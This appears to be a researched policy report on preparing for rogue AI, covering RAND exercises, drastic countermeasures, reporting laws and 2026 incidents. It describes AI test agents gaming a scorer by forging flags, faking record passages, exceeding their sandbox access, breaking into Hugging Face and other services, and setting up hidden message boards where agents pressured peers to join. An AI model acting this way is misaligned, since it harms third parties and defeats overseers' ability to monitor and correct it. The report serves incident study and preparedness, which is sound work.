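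## Exercises, response plans and reporting rules for a rogue AI

If a model started copying itself onto other people's machines, officials who had never dealt with a rogue AI might have only days to decide what to shut down and whom to call. In 2025 the American research organisation RAND rehearsed those decisions four times, with different players each time. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the exercise, called Robot Insurgency. The players acted as senior members of the US National Security Council and had two hours to agree on advice for the president.

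### The Robot Insurgency exercise

In the first turn, a huge cyberattack has hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States. Twenty-six people are dead in Los Angeles, other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, the players learn that the attackers are AI agents that nobody controls. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun taking over factories, but they do not communicate and their goals are unknown.

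The players' advice in the first turn depended mostly on whom they suspected. If China had attacked, they considered it an act of war and wanted to prevent a Chinese move elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that preferably included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's help quickly to lock down networks. The United States could hardly mobilise against China and work closely with it in the same week, so a wrong guess might make the right response impossible even after the attacker was identified.

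Waiting for certainty is also risky. Suppose the players think there is a 60 per cent chance that the attacker is a rogue AI, and that the wrong response would do 100 units of harm. Acting on their best guess would then do 40 units of harm on average. Waiting a week for a reliable answer is worthwhile only if the delay does less harm than that, and a rogue AI that doubled its number of copies every day would have 128 times as many by the end of the week. The players therefore looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible. They suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and preparing to disable dangerous robots and vehicles.

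An attack would probably be harder to attribute if many organisations could build AI agents. If only three could have built the agents responsible, investigators could request records from each. With thirty, and with open-weight models that anyone can run, there would be many more suspects, and a state could more plausibly claim that its own weapon had gone rogue. But having many capable investigators could help afterwards. China would have little reason to take America's word that an AI had attacked Chinese networks, and might be more willing to believe its own laboratories, or several neutral countries that had examined the evidence separately.

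Smith and colleagues also recorded what the players wished they had. The players wanted to capture and study the AI quickly, but most people with the necessary skills work for private companies, and the owners of the affected networks hold much of the evidence. They wanted to shut down only the most dangerous machines, but did not know which those were or whether the government could do it. Many robots come from abroad, so foreign manufacturers would have to help. In one run, players realised that the AI had probably compromised the telephone and internet systems they would need to coordinate a response. In all four runs, players wanted a back channel to China, preferably one set up before the crisis.

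Two groups also discussed what to tell the public, but neither settled the question. Some players thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines themselves, while others feared civilians would wreck equipment needed to end the crisis.

An exercise like this is useful for showing which questions slow officials down and which tools they turn to. It provides little evidence of how likely such an attack is or whether the tools would work, because RAND decided in advance what the AI would do. The players never had to trace the attack because RAND told them its source at the start of the second turn. Nobody played China or a cloud company, so the American players could only hope for foreign and corporate cooperation. Only 17 of the 50 players were current or former US officials, and 11 of those were in the same run. All four groups worried about attribution, but the main puzzle in the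 scenario they received was who had carried out the attack. RAND plans to give some future players better tools for tracing the attack, which would better test how much attribution changes their decisions.

### Last resorts

Some players wanted to strike back at the rogue AI, with measures ranging from isolating a data centre to setting off an electromagnetic pulse. Michael Vermeer, who helped write up the exercise, later examined the more drastic measures for RAND in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025). He assumes that the AI has spread around the world, or soon will, and threatens a catastrophe. He considers three responses that the United States might in theory carry out quickly and alone.

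One option is to detonate nuclear warheads high above the ground, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics and power lines below. The pulse peaks at about 50,000 volts per metre, enough to induce 500 volts in a one-centimetre antenna and destroy small components. But a windowless building with metal walls reduces the field to a tenth of its strength, and large data centres may be well shielded. Each detonation would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 detonations, with pauses between them for the atmosphere to recover.

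The pulses might leave many data centres intact while cutting off the electricity that people need to survive and fight back. Other nuclear powers would see what looked exactly like the start of a nuclear attack, and might retaliate. The United States could physically do this alone, but it could not hope to avoid starting a war without the prior understanding of every other nuclear-armed state. Vermeer doubts the option is viable.

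Shutting down the internet would be less destructive but difficult for different reasons. Networks use the Border Gateway Protocol to announce which addresses they can reach. If all the largest backbone companies withdrew their routes at once, most of the internet would become unreachable. However, most of these companies are probably based outside the United States, and automatic safeguards on other networks might reverse the change.

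A second method is to disable the domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run the root servers at the top of this system, nine of them in the United States and the others in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. All twelve would have to switch off their servers. If each had an independent 95 per cent chance of complying, the chance that all twelve complied would be only 54 per cent. Even if they all did, most lookups would keep working for about a day because other servers store copies of the records. An AI could also use the numerical addresses directly, which very few people could do.

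Governments could instead disconnect equipment by hand. Closing the 10 to 20 busiest internet exchanges and the main groups of undersea cables would probably disrupt most traffic. But engineers designed the internet to keep running when parts of it fail. There are more than 1,500 exchanges, along with satellites and private networks, and the AI could use whatever routes remained.

All these methods would also disrupt hospitals, payments and the defenders' own communications. None would remove the copies already on people's machines, so defenders would still have to search for them without the internet to coordinate their work.

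Vermeer considers AI tools more promising, though highly speculative. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves onto the machines the rogue AI was targeting and use up their computing power. A "hunter-killer AI" would find the rogue copies and delete them. These tools could do much less damage to infrastructure, but the defenders might lose control of them too. Strict limits would make a hunter safer but might leave it too weak to defeat the rogue AI. The defenders' main advantage is hardware, because they could give the hunter entire data centres while the rogue AI would have to steal its machines one by one.

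A hunter would also have to enter computers in many countries. Unless those countries had agreed beforehand, they might reasonably treat the entry as a foreign cyberattack. Several hunters from independent builders might catch more copies than a single hunter would, but each would be another AI that could go wrong.

Vermeer concludes that current tools are unlikely to stop a rogue AI that has already spread worldwide. Countries that had planned together could act sooner and more locally, for example by cutting the power to particular data centres. The paper leaves out such measures because it is about global action by one country, but they are probably more useful for most incidents.

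### Plans for less extreme incidents

Gruetzemacher sorts containment measures into three classes to help decide how far a response should go. Class 0 measures disrupt at most a single data centre, and a developer may be able to take them without outside help. Class 1 measures restrict networks, groups of data centres or robots. Class 2 measures shut down power or industrial production and would themselves cause a catastrophe, so Gruetzemacher reserves them for when people are about to lose control permanently.

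The framework also distinguishes accidents from deliberate resistance by an AI. In an accident, many AI systems might react to one another too fast for people to intervene, much as trading programs can crash a stock market. Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit-breakers, like the rules that halt trading when prices fall too quickly. These breakers would separate the AI systems, give people time to investigate, and be easy to reset. If an AI is resisting control, governments should instead escalate in steps, with increasingly senior officials authorising each one, and keep every measure in place until they have confirmed that the threat is gone.

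Responders would have to know which kind of incident they faced, but the framework does not cover detection or verification, the problem that occupied RAND's players for the whole first turn. A rogue AI might also learn to trip the circuit-breakers and so disable the systems its opponents were using.

Gruetzemacher suggests that a measure is justified when the incident is roughly as damaging as the measure itself. Officials must also allow for the chance that they are wrong. Suppose a network shutdown would cost 20 billion dollars and, if the threat is real, would have a 50 per cent chance of preventing 200 billion dollars of damage. The shutdown is worth ordering only if the threat is at least 20 per cent likely to be real. If hospitals and food suppliers had backup systems that reduced the cost of the shutdown to 5 billion dollars, the threshold would fall to 5 per cent. Better backups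 would therefore let governments act earlier, on weaker evidence. They would also be useful in other disasters, so governments could justify paying for them without first agreeing on how dangerous AI is.

RAND's July 2025 preparedness report focuses more on what happens before containment. It found no clear threshold for treating a loss of control as an emergency. Detection depends mostly on developers' own tests and monitoring, with limited checking by outsiders, and a model may behave differently during tests. The report recommends that developers write procedures for raising the alarm, practise them regularly, and prepare containment measures that they can adapt quickly. It also recommends that governments create reporting channels, protect whistleblowers and track computing power. National AI institutes would help coordinate the response across borders.

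The two plans assign the main responsibility differently, partly because RAND's plan focuses on catching incidents early and Gruetzemacher's on the worst incidents. A developer can stop a model on its own machines, but only a government can order a national network or a power station to shut down. Gruetzemacher adds that no single country could manage a widespread incident without getting help from other countries or violating their sovereignty, but the framework does not explain how countries would arrange that help.

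Chatham House argues that international organisations can prepare for AI incidents without waiting for a treaty. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, could extend its crisis arrangements to shocks caused by AI, and the UN's digital technology office could write procedures for cross-border incidents. This would be quicker than negotiating a treaty, but such procedures mostly help governments that already want to cooperate, so a rogue AI could still find a haven in a country whose government refused.

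Somebody also has to decide when to contact other countries. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* proposes eight criteria, applied in sequence. More criteria should reduce false alarms but could also make officials miss real emergencies. If an incident had to meet all eight, and officials had an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly rejecting a real emergency on each, they would miss 34 per cent of real emergencies. The Institute for Security and Technology instead uses graded warning levels, so officials can prepare before they are sure. The signs of level 4 include measurable harm and evidence that a model is strategically concealing something. Waiting for level 5 would be too late, because by then the means of control have failed and few options for containment remain.

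### The duty to report

Governments can use these plans only if somebody tells them about an incident. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours to alert the authorities if the incident puts people in imminent danger. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will give large developers 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois has passed a similar law. The European Union's AI Act requires makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. A voluntary EU code of practice from 2025 suggests two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five for a serious security breach, including a model copying its own parameters out of the company.

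The definition of an incident matters as much as the reporting deadline. SB 53 covers a loss of control that causes death or injury, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the state did not consider the Hugging Face intrusion serious enough to trigger the duty to report. A rogue AI could spend weeks quietly copying itself without hurting anyone, and it would be easiest to contain during those weeks.

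OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August 2026 it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*; Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). Requiring every developer to report incidents removes much of the disadvantage of admitting to one, provided regulators can discover incidents that companies hide.

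California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, did not need SB 53 to act. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* reports that his office opened an investigation in September and had served OpenAI with a subpoena by early October. LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) reports that Bonta sued in November, blaming the hack on a lack of safeguards. Liability for poor safeguards resembles the fixed standard of care that Varian found could work for weakest-link tasks, so the case may make developers more careful. But the lawsuit came about four months after the intrusion, which is a long time in a moderate takeoff.

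Incident reports can also inform later policy. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, explains that SB 53 is meant to produce evidence for that purpose. Governments may lock in rules that do not work if they regulate too early, or leave people exposed to serious risks if they wait. The law therefore lets developers, who have most of the expertise, choose their own safety practices, but requires them to disclose enough for the state to check them. The paper argues that California still has to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

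### Deadlines compared with the speed of AI

The table compares the main deadlines with two invented rates of growth. In the third column, the useful output of the best models doubles every 30 days, as it might in a quick but still moderate takeoff. In the fourth, a rogue AI doubles its number of copies every day and never runs out of machines.

| Rule | Deadline | Growth in the best models' output | Copies for each original copy |
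| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California, people in imminent danger | 1 day | 2% | 2 |
| EU code, serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 5% | 4 |
| New York, critical safety incident | 3 days | 7% | 8 |
| EU code, serious security breach | 5 days | 12% | 32 |
| California, critical safety incident | 15 days | 41% | 32,768 |

Even California's ordinary 15-day deadline is short enough for a report to influence rules for the next generation of models, but it is much too long for a warning about an attack in progress. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents took about 17,600 actions in five days during the July 2026 intrusion. The whole intrusion lasted a third of the time California allows. At their average rate, the agents would take more than 10,000 actions before a report was due in New York.

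These deadlines also start only when a developer learns of the incident, and the report goes to a regulator, which may need time to work out which hosting companies to warn. Even the 24-hour rule for notifying the WHO of outbreaks did not lead governments to contain COVID-19. To help with containment, a rule would probably have to require developers to warn hosts and victims immediately, even if the warning was incomplete, and send the full report to the regulator later. Immediate warnings would produce more false alarms, so hosts would need measures they could easily reverse, such as suspending an account for a few hours.

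### Which countries could respond

There seems to be no equivalent of the Global Health Security Index for rogue AI, so the evidence about national capacity is patchy. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) notes that China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics. This suggests that the Chinese authorities take such emergencies seriously, but it is not evidence that they could trace a rogue AI or shut it down. The Index ranked the United States first shortly before COVID-19, so even a detailed score for AI might not predict how well a country would do.

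The United States has more published analysis, much of it discouraging. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) considered how the federal government could detect and respond to a loss of control, and CNAS (2025) argued that uncertainty about the danger made a fast response more important. But RAND's players, many of whom had inside knowledge of the government, thought that in 2025 it lacked both the plan and the tools it needed. RAND's *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* reports a three-round survey of 24 American experts, conducted in early 2025, on 11 kinds of legal and policy measure. The experts doubted that most of the measures were feasible or desirable, and became more sceptical as the rounds went on. The report concluded that comprehensive federal action was unlikely in the near term. According to Duball, by October 2026 companies were starting to adopt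 a safety framework from President Trump that relies on self-regulation.

Several other countries have institutes that test advanced models. An international network of these institutes began in 2024 with nine countries and the European Union. Kenya was the only African member, and neither China nor any Latin American country belonged. The institutes can compare methods and tell one another about dangerous abilities, which should make a rogue AI easier to notice and trace, but testing a model does not give an institute the power to shut it down.

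Britain hopes to bring in more countries. In *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (2026), the UK Prime Minister's Office announced that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 includes both the United States and China, whose cooperation RAND's players considered vital. The Compact is still a proposal, and disclosing incidents would not by itself commit any country to acting on them. The UN Security Council can impose binding obligations on states, but any of its five permanent members can veto them. The Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI in September 2026, according to Stanciuc.

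The United States and China have most of the world's AI computing power, so they could probably reach most of the large data centres. But a country with a single suitable data centre could still become a haven for a rogue AI. To prevent this, its government would need the legal power to order a shutdown, someone on call at night, and data centre staff who know which machines to disconnect, but it would not need to build advanced AI.

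Governments may have a selfish reason to pay for this preparation. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues that countries should judge AI by the benefits that remain after accidents and misuse. For example, a country that gains 100 units from AI and loses 40 to incidents nets 60, while a later adopter that gains 80 and loses 10 nets 70. Companies can make the same calculation, but many that use AI agents are not ready for an incident. In a 2026 Deloitte survey cited by Jackson, only one in five companies already using AI reported having a mature system for governing autonomous agents.

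## The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face by OpenAI agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website lets people share AI models and datasets. Hugging Face noticed the intruders and removed them without knowing whose they were. A week later, OpenAI worked out that the agents were its own. A capable defender outside OpenAI made a real difference to how soon anyone noticed the break-in, but only OpenAI could switch the agents off.

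OpenAI describes the set-up in a technical report from August. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks, each requiring an agent to turn a particular software flaw into a working attack. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI left out the safeguards it applies to customers' versions. Each agent ran in a sandbox with no direct internet access and could install software only through an internal store that ran on a program called Artifactory. Some agents used GPT-5.6 Sol, but most of the damage came from agents using an unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work well with other agents.

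### Early signs inside OpenAI

The agents began leaving each other messages two months before the break-in. On 12 May, during training, an agent that needed a missing file put a note in the software store asking someone to upload it. Starting the next day, other agents found such notes and added their own, and the store gradually became a message board. By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in the store to reach the internet. Around that time, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using the board and saw agents going online without permission.

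On 27 June, a security tool detected scanning on OpenAI's research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using the store as a message board and as a route to other machines. The staff on call nevertheless advised that the run did not need to stop. The break-in at Hugging Face began two weeks later.

ExploitGym asks agents to hack, so the staff may have expected traffic that resembled an attack. But pausing a test is far less disruptive than shutting down a network, so much weaker evidence is enough to justify it. OpenAI has since adopted a rule closer to this standard. It expects staff to pause activity that triggers a severe alert unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

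Late on 4 July, the agents sent so much traffic through the store that it stopped working. The next day, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline, brought up a rebuilt version, blocked the flaw and reported it to JFrog, the maker of Artifactory. According to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July. By the end of 8 July, agents were back on the internet and had a new message board, where they wrote messages as folder names.

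OpenAI had repaired the store but not the models. The research agents had trained during the weeks when the first board existed, and OpenAI later found that training had reinforced their habit of improvising ways to communicate.

OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident detection and response were not aware of the board or its significance in early July. But one of its teams had seen the board in use in May, and responders had identified it again in June. The warning failed to reach the right people inside a single company, although people who favour having only a few AI developers often argue that a small group is easier to coordinate.

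### The break-in and its detection

Once online, agents looked for anything that might help with their tasks and inferred that Hugging Face might have it. On 10 July, one found 14 Hugging Face users' working credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the board. Early on Saturday 11 July, an agent uploaded a dataset designed to make Hugging Face's servers disclose secrets when they processed it. By the afternoon, agents were running their own commands on those servers. In less than 13 hours, they went from controlling one process to having administrator access across several clusters of machines. They also downloaded four private code repositories and some private data.

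OpenAI brought in investigators from METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July, posting more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most never used the board.

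According to Dubach's summary in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Hugging Face recovered records of 17,613 actions the agents took over about four and a half days, an average of one every 22 seconds. The agents were active inside Hugging Face's systems for about two and a half of those days, until the company cut off their access on 13 July.

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company uses language models to sort through security alerts, and a combination of signals they had picked out exposed the intruder. It then had AI agents reconstruct the attack from the logs, which took hours rather than the usual days. The commercial models it tried first refused the work, so it switched to an open-weight model, GLM-5.2. The company closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced stolen credentials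 and informed law enforcement.

The intrusion is good evidence that organizations can watch for misaligned AI without building the most capable models themselves. Hugging Face is an AI company, but it does not train models that compete with OpenAI's best. It had good enough AI and was monitoring its own network. OpenAI had much better models and access to the agents' records, but nobody there was using them to look for a break-in at another company.

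Even so, two and a half days is a long time when an attacker needs only half a day to take over several clusters. Among other improvements, Hugging Face announced a system that pages a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had slowed its response.

Hugging Face was also lucky in the timing. By the morning of 12 July, many of the agents' test runs had ended, including those of all the central coordinators that Wijk and colleagues identified. The agents had also found little that would help them with the test, and the attack weakened considerably a day before Hugging Face cut them off. Some agents were still active on 13 July, when they altered a private code repository and tried to propose further changes. An intruder that kept running until somebody stopped it would have tested Hugging Face's defences much more severely.

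### How two inquiries became one

Hugging Face could not tell where the agents had come from. Its announcement said that the model behind them was still unknown and might be hosted or open-weight. OpenAI got in touch the next day, 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether the break-in had affected its data.

On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about unusual account activity in its research environment, but responders initially saw no connection with Hugging Face. They then found that the agents had been storing material in a user's account at an outside company, which OpenAI calls Organization 1. On 20 July, they found Hugging Face credentials among the files from that account and contacted Hugging Face again.

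The answers quickly settled the matter. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the same credentials because the intruder had taken them. Its investigators had also found the address of OpenAI's software store and the same Organization 1 account. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

Each company had evidence that the other needed. Hugging Face knew what the intruder had done on its machines but could not see who was running it. OpenAI was running the agents but did not know that the stolen credentials matched a break-in somewhere else. It helped that Hugging Face had announced the attack before it knew the culprit, because OpenAI's staff had already heard of the incident when they found the credentials. Once the two companies compared their findings, they made the match in less than a day. By contrast, laboratories in China had the genome of the new coronavirus for at least five days before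 anyone abroad could use it.

OpenAI's discovery also involved some luck. The alert on 19 July came from an attack by agents on OpenAI's own systems, and that attack had played no part in the break-in at Hugging Face. Without it, OpenAI might have learned of its agents' involvement only when Hugging Face followed up the address in its logs.

### Switching off the source

Hugging Face protected itself by cutting the agents off on 13 July, but OpenAI's models kept running. Six days later, agents using a different unreleased model found keys that earlier agents had left in OpenAI's software store. They used the keys to regain administrator control of the store, then got into OpenAI's cloud systems and made changes that may have exposed some internal machines to the internet. The week between the expulsion at Hugging Face and OpenAI's response therefore allowed further harm.

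OpenAI began containment on 20 July. It stopped ExploitGym, deleted 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created, and disabled 311 parts of the store that they had used for messages. By 23 July, staff had reported that all work using this family of research models had stopped, and OpenAI had locked away the models' parameters. On 25 July, it halted all training and use of the research model and of models derived from it. One more version from the same family, which had little traffic, kept running until OpenAI found it and shut it down on 29 July.

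The developer took nine days to find and stop the last running version, although every version was on machines it controlled. Searching thirty unrelated hosts would presumably take longer.

Outsiders could block the agents' traffic and replace stolen credentials, but only OpenAI could stop the tests, restrict access to the research model's weights or change how it trained its next model. It could do so because it had never released the weights. The case supports having many watchers, but it also shows the advantage of having a single owner who can turn a dangerous model off.

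### Stepping stones

Between OpenAI and Hugging Face, the agents passed through several other organisations' services. From 9 to 13 July they kept tools and stolen data in the Organization 1 account, using a credential they had found in a public archive. They also took over an application that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open to anyone, and used it as a base for much of the attack. Modal told OpenAI that Modal's own platform had not failed. The agents also relayed requests through ordinary public websites, including one that takes screenshots of web pages. eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (2026) reports that, besides Hugging Face, they got into four accounts at four services using publicly exposed credentials.

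This could have happened even if all of these services were well run. If one user in a thousand leaves a working credential somewhere public, a service with 10,000 users has about ten for an agent to find. The agents needed only one careless user at each service, so keeping them out was a weakest-link task in which the weakest links were the services' customers.

OpenAI's account mentions no warning from any of these services, which might have served as extra watchers. The agents were using real accounts for ordinary customer activities, such as storing files, so an individual service may have had little to notice. Having thirty companies along an attacker's route helps only if at least one of them can see something odd.

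### What the agents were after

The agents were trying to pass a test, ExploitGym, that many of them could not pass honestly. It has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved, and at least some of those are probably impossible. The 198 unsolved tasks make up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An agent proves it has solved a task by producing a hidden piece of data called a flag. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to generate the flags without solving the tasks.

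The agents then assumed that the automatic scorer would check how they had obtained the flags. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI had not built that check, so the agents could have just submitted their answers. Instead, they spent days looking for ways to fool the scorer. This led to a serious intrusion at Hugging Face, which had no part in the test. The agents attacked it mainly because they hoped to find records there of other test runs that would reveal how scoring worked.

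This was a much narrower aim than survival or power. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to crash their own runs, because the results would help the others. Agents acting as recruiters pressured others to volunteer, particularly those with little time left. OpenAI describes agents taking credentials, code and test data, but not copying their own model's parameters to outside machines. The agents did deceive. Wijk and colleagues found small faked passages in about 7 per cent of the records they evaluated, but the reasoning they saw behind such tampering was about fooling the scorer rather than people.

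Detection therefore probably worked better here than it would against a system trying to stay hidden. Such a system would have had good reason to avoid overloading the software store in early July or leaving stolen material in public accounts where investigators could compare it. However, these agents caused this trouble without any grand ambition, and the habits that made it possible had grown stronger during ordinary training.

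The attack also bears on whether many AI agents can keep one another in check. Of 533 agents active on the board during the attack, more than 90 per cent soon joined in. They often recognised in their written reasoning that the activity was unethical and outside their task, but they joined because they thought it would help their "peers". All of these agents ran on models from a single developer, and most were working on the same problem, so they provided very few independent opinions.

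Giving a model a separate reviewing role may help with containment as much as using a model from a different developer. OpenAI later used records from the attack to test a system in which a second model's only job is to review risky actions before an agent takes them. It says that, in preliminary tests, the system would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. It also says that the monitoring it now applies to agents' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. Both claims are plausible, but OpenAI improved its detection methods after it knew what had happened, and the next incident may look different.

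### Outside checks on OpenAI's account

Wijk and colleagues had more access than outsiders usually get. They read over a thousand records, including the agents' unedited reasoning, and OpenAI invited them back twice when they said their data was incomplete. However, they spent only six days at its offices, and they had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, though they state that they disclosed every removal important to their conclusions.

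The most serious limit was on what the reviewers could investigate. OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the records they reviewed date from 7 July or later. The scope excluded the signs in May, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems and OpenAI's handling of its investigation. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* had pointed out beforehand that the review would be brief and would answer set questions rather than establish the root cause. There is thus an independent account of what the agents did, but the explanation of why staff let the run continue on 27 June rests mostly on OpenAI's word.

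Wijk and colleagues also acknowledge an incentive to be lenient, since being too hard on a company that had let them in might lead other companies to refuse outside investigators. They kept this in mind while negotiating the wording, but they stand by their conclusions. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the investigation. A regulator with a legal right to see the records would not need a company's invitation.

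In September, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany without any special access, found signs that OpenAI's agents had taken over two Hugging Face users' accounts as early as 13 May and sent oddly formatted files to Hugging Face's servers. Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026), a Reuters report, says other researchers agreed that this looked like a search for a way in. OpenAI replied that it had already disclosed the 13 May event. Its report does describe an agent using one exposed credential to look for a file that day, but the researchers thought the activity went further.

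Wiedermann-Moeller believes that catching the probing in May could have prevented the attack in July. That is possible, but neither OpenAI nor he and the other researchers found evidence that the probing succeeded or was part of the later break-in. Nobody outside OpenAI found the probing for four months. Independent researchers are evidently good at correcting the record, which helps people prepare for the next incident, but they can't replace someone who notices an incident in time to act.

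A safety group called the Nightingale Collective discovered another incident, involving malicious activity by OpenAI's agents at RubyGems, a public library of software packages. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI's employees realised their AI was responsible only after the group had found the activity.

### Escapes at other developers

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic began to check its own hacking tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had also broken into the real systems of three organisations, in six of the 141,006 runs Anthropic checked. The earliest incidents dated from April. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, an outside company that provided the test environments.

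Anthropic was able to reach two of the three organisations, and unlike Hugging Face, neither had noticed anything. Most organisations lack an AI company's staff or tools, and an attacker that takes some passwords and a few hundred rows of data is easier to miss than one that moves through several clusters in a weekend. Three victims are too few for an estimate, but they suggest that counting the organisations an agent might attack would greatly overstate how many would notice it.

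Automatic defences did better in one case. A Claude model uploaded a malicious software package to PyPI, the main public library of Python packages, and PyPI's security systems removed it after about an hour without anyone at Anthropic knowing. By then, 15 machines had installed it. One was a scanner that a security company used to check new packages for malware, and Claude used credentials from that scanner to get further into the company's systems. Systems that inspect dangerous material can therefore give an attacker a way in.

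Anthropic thinks these incidents were closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because the models were doing their assigned task and mostly believed that their targets were simulated. That seems fair for some of the runs, but in the four runs that affected one organisation, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that the target was real and carried on. An unreleased research model stopped once it reached the same conclusion. Anthropic later tested newer models in a simulated copy of the PyPI case and found that they took harmful actions much less often, though still at concerning rates. The newer models took those actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so the result may not carry over to real systems.

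Meta disclosed a similar case on 5 August. In a letter to the company two days later, the US senator Blunt Rochester (2026) identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and asked about Meta's safeguards. Shepparton News' *Meta's AI model hacked another company during testing* quotes Meta as saying that a configuration error by Irregular had let the model onto the internet. Irregular said this was the same problem it had disclosed alongside Anthropic. CyberInsider's *Meta says AI model hacked third-party company during cyber testing* reports Irregular's view that the model had not escaped a sandbox or carried out a sophisticated attack.

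Three of the nine developers at or near the frontier have therefore reported that their models broke into other organisations' systems in 2026. The worked example of containment gave each builder an independent 1 per cent chance of producing a rogue AI. If each developer had the same independent chance of an incident like these in 2026, the probability of three or more of the nine having one would be about 1 in 12,000. Either the chance is much higher than 1 per cent or the developers' failures are connected, and probably both are true. Anthropic and Meta used the same supplier, and their incidents had the same cause, so they count as fewer than two independent origins. One supplier can cause accidents at several developers, but correcting its mistake can also prevent several accidents.

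Other incidents may also have gone unreported. Anthropic found its incidents because it went looking for them after OpenAI's announcement. A developer that has not searched its records may have had similar incidents without knowing it, so a developer that has reported none is not necessarily safer than one that has reported three.

The number of runs may matter as much as the number of developers. Six break-ins in 141,006 runs is about one in 23,500, so at that rate a batch of 50,000 runs would contain about two on average. This is only a rough guide, because Anthropic's cases all came from faulty test environments and four of them came from the same scenario. Still, a single developer that runs agents by the million could create more opportunities for an escape than many smaller developers combined. Reducing the number of developers would do little good if the remaining ones ran all the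 tests that the others would have run.

People without advanced AI also caught one attempt. In a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source software project and invented online identities to pressure the maintainer. ChannelWise's *Another day, another rogue AI attack* reports that the human maintainer spotted the code and refused it. The institute had deliberately given the agent internet access, so this was not an escape. The case shows that a person who checks every change before accepting it can stop an attack without knowing an AI is behind it.

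### Patterns across incidents

No organisation saw everything that happened in 2026. Hugging Face detected an intruder but not its source, two of Anthropic's victims noticed nothing, and OpenAI missed activity by its own agents until outsiders pointed it out. *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a September 2026 brief from the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, concludes more generally that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern. It adds that AI failures can cross company and national borders.

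This supports distribution but also shows a risk in it. If one company had all the world's agents, it would in principle have all the evidence, but nobody else could check whether it was reading that evidence properly, and in June OpenAI was not. If thirty companies each have one incident and keep quiet, each may conclude that it suffered a freak accident. July and August 2026 went better because Hugging Face published what it knew within three days of expelling the agents, and OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its own records.

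The panel does not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is and cautions that stopping these agents does not prove that people will keep control of more capable ones. It describes how aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity handle similar problems and offers their methods as options for governments, without recommending any.

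## Defenders' access to capable models

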